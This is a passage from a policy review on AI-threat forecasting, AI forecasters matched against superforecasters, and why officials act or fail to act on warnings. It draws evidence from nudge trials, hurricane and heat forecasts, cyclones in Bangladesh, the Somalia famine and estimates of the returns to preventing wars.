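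In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts did, with narrower ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

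Much of the uncertainty comes from multiplying estimates together. If each of the four quantities could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of sixteen, though independent errors partly cancel, so a factor of four would be more typical. Comparisons within a model can be more reliable than its total. If better backups halve the damage from each successful attack, they halve the expected harm whether there are a hundred attackers or a thousand, provided the attackers don't change their behaviour in response. A hospital network could use such a model to rank its defences even if it didn't trust the overall figure.

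### Why decision-makers leave forecasts unused

RAND's review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did a few years ago. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2060, and in a survey a year later it was 2047. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues treat the direction of this shift as a fairly reliable signal, because surveys, markets and models based on computing power all show it.

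They have little confidence in the dates. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 69 years later than for human-level machine intelligence. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, since it is a single event that had not occurred when they wrote, and skill on short-run questions may not carry over. The best-known forecasting models come from small teams, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Public tests of AI ability also quickly become less informative, as developers train for them or the questions leak into training data.

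Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would lower that to 10% or leave it at 20%. The hospital calculation assumed that protection would halve the loss, but real managers would have to forecast that effect too.

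The review proposes asking more conditional questions about how risks or timelines would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices. The biorisk study did this for safeguards, but LEAP's ninth wave mostly did not. A funder could often make a forecast more useful by changing the question, without making the forecaster more accurate. It is uncertain how much this would increase the use of forecasts. The review does not measure the effect, and it notes that AI passed several remarkable milestones without any single one causing a dramatic change in policy.

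Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasting is worth paying for even if the right strategy is to prepare for many possible futures, because good indicators help officials decide what to watch and when to revise their plans. They propose funding independent attempts to break the leading models, forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, continually renewed capability tests, models of how AI spreads through the economy, and measures of how much AI research AI systems do themselves. They concede that on the shortest timelines most of this work would come too late to matter.

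### Which errors money can reduce

Some forecasting errors occur because nobody has done work that is plainly possible. The virology forecast is the best example. When the study began, nobody had compared AI models with teams of top virologists on the test. When researchers made that comparison, they corrected an error of about five years by measuring what AI could already do, rather than by finding better forecasters. A funder who wants to reduce such errors should pay for frequent testing and then update the forecasts that depend on the results.

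Too little work has also gone into the cyber models, with human experts supplying estimates for only one of the nine. Several improvements would not require a scientific breakthrough. More experts, and better records of how many attackers are active and how often they attempt attacks, would narrow some of the ranges. Independent checks of the AGI models would catch mistakes, and if forecasts used standard wording, readers could tell how much of the disagreement is real.

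Other errors come from deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or how to model them. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. They disagree about whether present methods can lead to AGI, how quickly AI would improve once it did most AI research, and how fast the economy would change. Participants in the tournament had months to persuade each other about AI risk and still disagreed substantially at the end. Paying for more discussion of the same evidence would probably not resolve these disagreements.

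Rare events make this worse, because experience teaches forecasters little about them. Suppose one expert thinks the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. The chance of going ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the first expert is right and 86% if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, be only 53% confident in the lower one. Forecasters get feedback much faster on nearer-term questions. For example, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome of a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. But the answers to such questions settle only one part of the disagreement about epidemics.

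Forecasts of many threats contain both kinds of error. A funder can pay to find out whether an AI model helps a novice break into a hospital's network. Whether thousands of novices will want to try depends on choices that criminals may not have made yet. Extra money is therefore likely to improve forecasts of AI capabilities more than forecasts of the harm that follows.

### AI forecasters and the next dollar

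AI has meanwhile made ordinary forecasts very cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes paying $8 for an AI system's estimate of the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes to produce an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources. Another company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The human's forecast would presumably have cost more. Nobody will know before 2040 whether any of the three was good.

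On questions that have resolved, the best AI systems are now about level with the best humans. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, scores AI systems against superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat superforecasters on the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems had matched the superforecasters but not yet beaten them, though progress was again faster than forecast.

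In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity, objecting that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 in which people worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. It also suspects that AI systems copy the prediction-market prices they see, since the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) lends this some support. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat the market price on market questions. The 527 include the superforecasters' median, however, so the result doesn't show that humans are better. The institute acknowledged that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

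In a newer test that avoids the old baseline, Metaculus has its ten professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every AI system.

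These contests are better evidence about everyday forecasting than about forecasting AI threats. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards short time horizons and standard data series. An AI system that matches superforecasters on next month's interest rates may do no better than they would on an epidemic in 2028, and superforecasters were badly wrong about AI progress itself. In the cyber study, the language models' narrower ranges may simply reflect overconfidence.

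For routine questions, though, the low price weakens the case for paying people to produce more forecasts. If a hospital network can buy a good estimate for a few dollars, a grant to produce another adds little. Funders can improve forecasts more by paying for information that an AI system cannot find online, such as results from tests of unreleased models or records of attacks that victims did not disclose.

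The same low price makes conditional forecasts affordable. A network comparing ten defences at five levels of AI capability needs 50 forecasts, which would cost $400 at Alexander's price. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, sees this as the main promise of AI forecasting in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He argues that people can rarely decide what to do from a single probability, and that having human forecasters analyse every alternative is often too slow and expensive. The contests score predictions of what will happen, but not predictions of what a decision would change. A funder could usefully pay to test AI systems on the second kind, for example by having them predict the results of trials in which only some hospitals adopt a defence.

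Cheap forecasts also make responsiveness more valuable, since the hospital network gained more from having managers who were more prepared to respond when those managers had a good forecast to act on. The effect should be largest for frequent harms such as fraud and ransomware, where forecasters can check their predictions against each year's losses, and smallest for rare catastrophes, where human and machine forecasters have almost no track record.

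## Why do correct warnings go unanswered, and does stronger evidence help?

The bottleneck argument and the credibility reply differ on whether better evidence makes officials more likely to act. To study why officials ignore warnings, political scientists have mostly looked back at wars and mass killings. Economists have instead studied what officials did after receiving research findings.

### Signals, expectations and costs

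In a Type B failure, officials receive a correct warning but do nothing. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) attributes such failures to several influences on how receptive officials are. One is the strength of the signal, meaning how clearly it stands out from the ambiguous and misleading reports around it, which forecasters can improve. Another is what officials already expect, because they need far more evidence to accept a report that contradicts their expectations than one that fits them. Officials are also influenced by the benefits and drawbacks of recognising a signal. If they accept that an attack is coming, they have to decide how to respond, and they may dislike every option. George and Holl argue that expectations and these benefits and drawbacks can matter more than the strength of the signal.

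The Korean War shows how officials can doubt a warning when believing it would force an unwelcome choice. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described a Pacific defence line that excluded the country. Reports of a North Korean build-up reached Washington in the months that followed. Officials who believed them would have had to reverse a settled policy or knowingly leave South Korea to be overrun, and doubting the reports was easier. North Korea invaded on 25 June, and within a week President Truman had ordered American ground troops to defend the South. The government could reverse its policy, but it took an invasion to make it do so. A more precise warning would have left officials with the same choice.

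An example shows how the three influences combine. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack, then receives a report that is ten times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when one isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the official's estimate should rise to 9%. A colleague who started at 20% should reach 71% after reading the same report.

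How strong the evidence must be also depends on the downsides of acting. If the first official would act at a 5% risk, the report is strong enough. If acting means overturning a policy, so that the official would act only at a 50% risk, the report would have to be 99 times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times, which is 19 times the strength needed to reach 5%. Forecasters can seldom improve a signal that much, but a change in policy or in the downsides of acting can lower the threshold in one step.

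In practice, people don't keep belief and cost as separate as Bayes' rule does. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, reviews evidence that people accept ambiguous information when it suits their existing views and find fault with it when it doesn't. People also tend to risk a larger loss later rather than accept a certain loss now. The hospital managers must choose between a certain cost of $2 million and a 10% chance of losing an extra $50 million. If they prefer to gamble, confirming that the chance is 10% won't change their minds.

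Woocher observes that people who design warning systems usually try to make forecasts more accurate or get them to policymakers through better channels. Woocher considers both worthwhile, but neither addresses the biases in how policymakers weigh risks once they have the forecast. Psychologists had proposed methods for correcting these biases, but when Woocher wrote, the methods had not yet been shown to work in real warning systems.

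### Warnings as attempts to persuade

The warning itself may also be at fault. Meyer and Otto (2016) argue in *How to warn* that research on conflict prevention puts too much weight on political will and takes the quality of the warning for granted. They distinguish signs of danger from warnings. After a war, investigators can usually find signs in the files, but many were in routine reports that weren't presented as warnings or were so hedged that a busy reader could miss the point. Counting all of these as ignored warnings makes officials look less receptive than they were.

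In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask when a warning gets policymakers to pay attention, change their attitudes and mobilise. Their book, *Warning about War*, compares the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. All six had committed themselves to preventing conflict, so any failures occurred where conditions for heeding warnings were relatively good. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* reports that a warning's persuasiveness depended on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient.

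This partly supports the credibility reply, but a forecaster can have an excellent record and no relationship with the decision-maker. A funder who accepts this account would pay people to brief hospital managers regularly and in plain terms over several years. This would cost much less than a forecasting platform and would not make forecasts more accurate.

Even a clearly worded warning can get too weak a response. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion, its timing and several ways it might unfold. They released much of this to the public, and the CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* judges that the policy response still fell short of the warning. This is one insider's view, based on experience of those months, and nobody knows whether a stronger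 response would have stopped the invasion. But few warnings have been as explicit or as public, so poor communication cannot explain every failure.

### What politicians gain by preparing

Politicians who prepare for a disaster may gain no votes for it at the next election. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared changes in federal disaster spending with changes in the presidential vote within each of more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004, after allowing for national swings. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending produced no measurable gain. The federal budget also favored relief, with an average of $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness.

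Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over the life of the investment. These figures are averages over the projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably return less. But even a much lower return would have given voters good reason to reward preparedness.

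The form of the spending explains why voters ignored preparedness better than its timing does. Voters rewarded relief only when it consisted of direct payments to people or businesses, such as compensation for lost crops, and gave no credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Timing is a weaker explanation because voters ignored even projects that began and ended within a single term, not just those whose benefits came after the president had left office. Most protection against AI threats would be a shared benefit, such as backups that keep a hospital running.

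Voters may care about prevention more than these results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted government agreed. Support for prevention held up after respondents read arguments for relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical governors more for spending on prevention. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures, which suggests that support for prevention isn't limited to surveys, where it may be easier to express.

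The two studies are consistent if voters want prevention but don't notice it when governments provide it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few journalists cover a new flood wall. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, part of the lack of political will comes from misjudging voters. Publicity for preparedness, or showing politicians the polls, might correct this cheaply, though nobody has yet shown that doing so changes what governments spend.

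### What 30 American cities did with good evidence

In an essay on conflict prevention, Monnier and colleagues blame poor incentives more than weak evidence, but they also report that governments and donors typically ask for more data and certainty before they act. If those requests are sincere, better evidence should lead to more action. The essay doesn't test this, and wars are too rare and too varied to allow a clean test. City governments make thousands of smaller decisions, and researchers have been able to track what happens to the evidence in those cases.

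*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) traced what happened after 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. The cities ran the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do. In a typical trial, some residents with unpaid traffic fines got the usual letter, others got a simpler one, and the city compared how many paid. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

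There were few obvious obstacles to turning the evidence into policy. Each trial tested changes on the city's own residents, the changes cost little, and the staff who would have to adopt them had helped design them. Lawyers and communications teams had approved the wording before each trial began. Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department involved which communications it was now sending, and they received answers for all 73 trials.

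The cities had adopted the nudge in 20 cases, or 27%. They adopted 30% of the nudges with a positive and statistically significant effect, 25% of those with a positive but inconclusive result, and 25% of those that had made no difference or done harm. Adoption rose from 17% for nudges with effects in the bottom third to 38% for those in the top third, but this difference could be due to chance. Bigger cities, cities with a certificate for using data well, and cities where the original staff member still worked were each somewhat more likely to adopt, but these differences could also be due to chance.

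Whether the city had added the nudge to an existing communication predicted adoption far better than anything else about the trial. Cities kept the nudge in 67% of cases when they had added it to a letter or email they were already sending, but in only 12% when they had created a new communication for the trial. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff, government workers and others to predict the results. Their average guess for the overall adoption rate, 32%, was close, but they expected a gap of only 11 percentage points between existing and new communications, when the actual gap was 55.

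DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. If a department already sends a yearly reminder, someone has the job of sending it and can act on the evidence by changing the text. A new reminder needs a person, a budget line and a place in the calendar, and without them it stops when the trial ends. Where cities failed to adopt a new communication, they nearly always sent nothing. The gap was about the same for emails and text messages, so the cost of paper and postage doesn't explain it. It was also just as large between trials in the same city, so it doesn't come from comparing efficient cities with inefficient ones. But the trials weren't randomly assigned to old or new communications, so some unmeasured difference could still account for part of the gap.

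The weak overall effect of evidence hides a sharp split. The counts below follow from the percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report.

| Nudges the city adopted | Result not clearly positive | Result clearly positive | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to an existing communication | 5 of 11 (45%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Sent as a new communication | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 23 (4%) | 6 of 52 (12%) |
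| **All trials** | **10 of 40 (25%)** | **10 of 33 (30%)** | **20 of 73 (27%)** |

Good evidence seems to have doubled the chance of adoption where a routine already existed. Without one, the cities dropped 22 of the 23 ideas that their own trials had just shown to work. The doubling rests on only 21 trials and would have nearly disappeared if four decisions had gone differently. Still, the results suggest that stronger evidence can be decisive in departments where someone already has the job of acting on it, and close to useless elsewhere.

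The cities improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points. If they had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, they would have gained 2.70 points. Nudges that worked twice as well, adopted at the same rate, would have raised the gain to 1.78 points, so the cities would have gained more by adopting every nudge that worked than by doubling how well the nudges worked.

City staff gave a similar explanation. DellaVigna and colleagues asked employees about 25 of the trials in which a nudge had worked but the city had not adopted it, and also surveyed 45 officials from other cities. Both groups rated seven kinds of help and put priority from decision-makers first, followed by practical support, training, staff and money. They put stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

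Evidence also had some influence beyond the original letters. In 22% of the trials, the city reported using a similar nudge elsewhere or running further experiments, and this was more common after a clearly positive result. DellaVigna and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because it rests on what staff happened to mention. Even so, the 27% figure leaves out some of the good the evidence did.

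### Brazilian mayors who changed policy

A larger experiment in Brazil suggests the opposite. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities whose 2016 convention drew the mayors of 1,818 small and medium-sized towns. They invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials showing that the letters worked. In a trial in Peru, simple reminders raised compliance by 10%, and letters adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The mayors also received a printed summary.

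About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Fifteen to 24 months later, Hjort and colleagues asked officials in each town whether it sent reminders, and 32% of comparison towns did. Attending raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the increase was roughly four points, which is a good result for one short talk.

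Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the research findings may not have caused all of this. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, or come home thinking more about unpaid taxes. A plain recommendation without studies behind it might have worked as well. Two results suggest that the findings did matter. More than a year later, mayors who attended and their tax officials still believed more strongly in the letters. Their towns also did not take up another common tax policy that the session hadn't covered.

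The Brazilian and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. In the American cities, every department had received a report, and DellaVigna and colleagues compared how departments responded to strong and weak evidence. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had heard the evidence with mayors who mostly had not. A funder can conclude from both that giving existing evidence to people who haven't seen it may achieve more than improving evidence that the recipients already have.

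The recipients also differed. A Brazilian mayor can order the finance department to send letters, which gives the work the priority that American city employees said it lacked. Existing routines may also have helped in Brazil. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of towns that already sent a letter to adopt the recommended wording, compared with 3% of other towns. The 42% figure is very uncertain, and a different model fits the data about as well.

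In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 mayors and other municipal officials to predict how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their predictions substantially towards the study's finding, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

The officials also gave more weight to larger studies, but much less than statistics would justify. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so an ideal statistical reader would have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their prior opinion. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. They gave the larger of two American studies 5.4 times the weight of the smaller, though it had 38 times as many participants. This mildly supports the credibility reply, because if officials treat forecasts the same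 way, a forecaster with a much better record will persuade them somewhat more, though by less than the record justifies.

The officials showed no general tendency to favor findings that confirmed their views, although Woocher's review suggests they would. They also gave good and bad news about equal weight, whereas policymakers in a similar study by Vivalt and Coville responded more to good news. One possible reason for the officials' open-mindedness is that they answered privately on a tablet and did not have to change anything if they accepted the study's result. According to George and Holl, officials become much harder to convince when believing something commits them to an expensive or embarrassing decision.

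### From tax letters to rare catastrophes

A funder cannot use these percentages to estimate how many governments will act on a warning about an AI-enabled epidemic. A city can find out within months whether a letter works by running a trial and counting the payments, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, so the case for preparing rests on forecasts that experts dispute. A letter also costs almost nothing and meets almost no opposition, while a serious safeguard may cost billions, and the companies that have to pay for it will resist. One mayor can approve a letter, whereas protection against an epidemic requires action by several agencies and probably a legislature. These differences suggest that evidence will influence governments less on catastrophic threats than it did on tax reminders.

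High stakes may also help. The employees who let good nudges lapse said that their leaders had other priorities, and a credible warning of mass deaths is much more likely to reach a leader than a trial of two parking-fine letters. A convinced leader can create a routine that no junior official could, as Truman did with troops once the invasion had begun. The experiments are weak evidence about such cases, because they measured whether organisations kept up a small habit for years. They also don't show whether quicker action would be wise, since officials who respond more readily to true warnings will probably do the same with false ones.

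The finding about routines probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on what the letters were about. A hospital network whose technicians meet every month to choose which software flaws to fix can use a better forecast at the next meeting by moving the most likely targets up the list. If acting on the forecast requires a night-time monitoring team that doesn't exist, somebody has to win a budget, hire people and defend the expense every year. Money for better forecasts should therefore do more good where a routine for using them already exists. When the team is missing, a funder would do better to pay for its first two years, or persuade the chief executive to make the monitoring someone's job, and improve the forecast afterwards.

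The European Union's security research institute, EUISS, advises designers of warning systems to choose the early action first, and only then the data and the time span of the forecast. It notes that organisations often hire data analysts before deciding what their models should inform. The EU's own conflict warning system assesses risks one to four years ahead, which suits the slow remedies it is meant to guide, such as education and youth employment programmes.

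Familiar threats are easier to fit into this arrangement than new ones. Hospitals already patch software and keep backups, so they can handle warnings about AI-assisted break-ins as part of that work. A government that has never had to shut down a runaway AI model has no monthly meeting where a better estimate of that risk would change the agenda. Judging by the 23 new letters, even excellent evidence may achieve little there until someone with authority assigns the work.

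## What have storms, famines and wars shown about the returns to each?

A hurricane forecast goes to people who already have the job of acting on it. Before Hurricane Irma reached Florida in 2017, the federal government awarded Miami-Dade County more than $13 million for protective measures, including over 9,500 hours of police overtime. Economists have measured the value of more accurate forecasts in a system like this. The evidence on response is rougher. Apart from Healy and Malhotra's study of American preparedness spending, most of it comes from comparing death tolls.

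### Hurricane forecasts

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. For each county, they reconstructed the official wind forecast for one to three days ahead and compared it with the actual wind. They first checked whether anyone acted on the forecasts, and found that counties forecast to have winds above 30 metres per second, close to hurricane force, received $36 million more in federal protective spending than counties forecast to have little wind.

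Molina and Rudik then compared counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors. Where the forecast wind speed was about 10 metres per second too low, damage was $220 million higher. The storm was no worse in those counties, so the most likely explanation is that people prepared too little.

From this they derive a formula for what a small improvement is worth:

value of improvement = 2 × present uncertainty × extra damage per unit of squared error

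Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of the forecast error, which averaged 1.4 metres per second. For a county with hurricane-force winds, the last term was about $5.5 million, so reducing the uncertainty was worth about $15 million per metre per second in each hurricane. If nobody acted on forecasts, errors would cause no extra damage and the last term would be zero. In counties with weaker winds, Molina and Rudik found no measurable benefit.

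Errors in forecast wind speed shrank by about 0.4% a year before 2007. That year, the government set up a project to improve hurricane forecasts, and errors then shrank by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress cut the total cost of later hurricanes, including the cost of protection, by 19%, or $2 billion per hurricane. The project spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019. It probably didn't cause all of the improvement, since forecasters also use satellites and computers that other budgets pay for. But even if it caused only a tenth, it would have returned roughly $20 for each dollar spent, over the 26 hurricanes after 2007.

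Molina and Rudik also compare this saving with another economist's estimate of what the best possible long-term investment in protection would save by reducing the added damage from climate change. The forecast improvements saved about half as much. This is the closest the research comes to a direct comparison of the two investments, but it measures real forecast improvements against a hypothetical, ideal building programme and leaves out what each would cost.

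They add that accurate forecasts matter more in the United States because the country has built so little permanent protection. Response spending can raise or lower the value of a forecast. A sea wall that works in every storm lowers it, because the town behind the wall has less to gain from knowing tomorrow's wind speed. Evacuation crews raise it because they need to know where to go.

### Temperature forecasts

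Most forecasts concern less dramatic weather. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, matched every death in the mainland United States from 2005 to 2017 with the previous day's local temperature forecast. They compared days with similar temperatures but different forecasts. When the forecast for a day averaging above 30°C was one degree too low, the additional deaths over six days equalled about 3% of a normal day's total. Forecasts that were too high did not save lives, so they did not offset these deaths.

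Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical error would save about 2,200 lives a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1,000 to 3,500.

| Forecast average temperature | Days per year | Lives saved per year by halving errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | 35 | 116 |
| 0–15°C | 136 | 790 |
| 15–30°C | 188 | 1,291 |
| Above 30°C | 6 | 46 |
| **All** | **365** | **2,243** |

The figures for very cold and very hot days are highly uncertain. If they are right, a better forecast saves about seven lives on a hot day and about as many on a warm one, but there are 30 times as many warm days. The benefit came mainly from the ordinary forecasts that people check before deciding what to do, and little of it came from official heat warnings.

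People respond to forecasts with small adjustments that add up across a country. When the forecast for a hot day was one degree higher, people spent 40 fewer minutes on leisure and more time on work and housework, and homes used slightly more electricity. At a standard value of $9.5 million per life, halving forecast errors would save lives worth $21 billion a year. After allowing for the cost of acting on forecasts, Shrader and colleagues put the net value at $2.1 billion, about twice the yearly budget of the National Weather Service. At the recent rate of progress, forecasters would need 22 years to halve their errors.

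The study also offers some support for the credibility reply. Forecasts had less effect on deaths in counties where they were usually less accurate, which suggests that people rely on them less there. The county estimates are noisy, and places with unpredictable weather may differ in other ways. But Molina and Rudik found that federal protective spending also depended on how uncertain the hurricane forecast was, so officials may also adjust how much they trust forecasts.

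Better forecasts would save more lives per person among white Americans than among other groups. Shrader and colleagues suggest this may be because people differ in the information they get, how much they trust it or how free they are to act on it. For example, a roofer who can't choose when to work gets little from an accurate heatwave forecast.

### Bangladesh's cyclones

The cyclone that hit what is now Bangladesh in 1970 killed about 500,000 people, according to Haque, Hashizume and colleagues in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*. Human Progress' *Bangladesh has become much more resilient to cyclones* repeats another estimate of just over 300,000. A cyclone in 1991 killed almost 140,000 people, and Cyclone Sidr killed 4,234 in 2007.

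Over those decades, Bangladesh improved its forecasts, its warnings and its protection for people on the coast. Its weather service gained three radar stations and access to American and Japanese satellite data. The Red Crescent's Cyclone Preparedness Programme, launched in 1970, grew to more than 20,000 volunteers, who passed on warnings by megaphone because most people on the coast had no radio or television. The number of shelters grew from 42 in 1970 to about 1,500 before Sidr. The country also built embankments and replanted mangrove forests, which weaken the surge of seawater that causes many of the deaths.

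Haque and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence on the precise effect of the shelters, the embankments or the awareness campaigns, though together they appear to have saved millions of lives. They report that households with radios had lower death rates, which suggests that receiving the warning mattered. They also report that death rates could be twice as high among people with no sturdy building to shelter in. That difference is far too small to explain a hundredfold fall in deaths by itself. The volunteers' contribution is even harder to isolate, because they both spread the warning and help people act on it.

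When the 1991 cyclone struck, part of the system was missing. The volunteer programme was two decades old, but flooding had left only two in five shelters usable. Some of the later fall in deaths was luck. Bishop Grosseteste University's *BGU lecturers suggest improved disaster risk reduction policy for Bangladesh* notes that every severe cyclone since 1991 has come ashore at the Sundarbans, a huge mangrove forest, or further west. Deaths would probably have fallen less if those storms had hit more exposed parts of the coast.

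Myanmar, on the same bay, fared much worse when Cyclone Nargis struck in May 2008, six months after Sidr. More than 140,000 people died or were presumed dead. Forecasters abroad had warned of the storm several days earlier. Haque and colleagues blame the poor spread of information and the government's failure to take responsibility, and note that nobody had published any information about shelters. The two storms struck different coasts, so the response can't account for the whole difference in deaths. But a more accurate forecast would have done little to help people who never heard it or had nowhere to go.

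Forecast accuracy still mattered in Bangladesh, where people gave earlier false alarms as one reason for staying at home. They also cited fear of losing their property and the poor state of the shelters, problems that a better forecast does not address.

### Somalia's famine and early cash

A famine develops over months, so aid agencies have far more time to act than a coastal village does before a storm. In August 2010, the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) predicted poor rains in the Horn of Africa. Its later updates warned that herding families in southern and central Somalia were likely to run extremely short of food, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). FEWS NET warned specifically of famine in March 2011, and the United Nations declared one in July. The aid system mobilised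 only after that declaration, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why doesn't predicting African famines prevent them?* The famine probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them children under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017).

The forecasters were probably not to blame for this. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) calls the 11 months of warnings notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality. FEWS NET was judging its own work, but Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, also conclude that the warning systems had clearly identified the risk and that timely action did not follow. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* finds the same delay in food emergencies across the Horn and the Sahel over three decades, and observes that the aid system has responded by investing in early warning. If the bottleneck argument is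 right, that money went to the part of the system that already worked.

Donors did respond to the declaration, which was authoritative and hard to ignore. This does little to support the credibility reply, because a famine declaration confirms that people are already starving, and no forecast can offer that certainty in advance. *A dangerous delay*, a review of the response to the 2011 drought, recommends acting decisively on early warnings without waiting for certainty. More money for response might not have been enough either. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia and had banned several aid agencies, while American anti-terrorism law made donors wary of sending aid there.

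Donors can avoid some of the delay by agreeing beforehand which forecast will release the money. In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of 23,434 households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh when forecasts showed a severe flood coming. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that had not been paid. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better and had lost fewer possessions.

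The World Food Programme did not choose the recipients by lottery, so some of the difference may have had other causes. The comparison was also between early cash and no cash, so it doesn't show how much more paying before the flood helped than paying after it. Still, the scheme paid for the forecast and the response together, and officials had agreed before the water rose on when to act. False alarms would also have done little harm, because a poor family can use $53 even if the flood never comes.

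### The return on preventing wars

The largest returns claimed for acting early are for preventing war. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in countries with it. These figures come from a simulation, which Monnier and colleagues don't mention when they cite them as the business case for prevention.

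The simulation sorts countries into 12 stages of conflict risk, using a machine-learning model's forecasts from about six million news articles. Past data give the chance of moving from one stage to another. In a simplified version with four stages, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of staying there for the next quarter and a 2% chance of moving to high risk. A country in serious conflict can't return directly to safety, so each war brings years of further danger. The simulated government can pay to improve these odds, and the simulation adds up the deaths, displacement, aid and lost economic output that this spending avoids.

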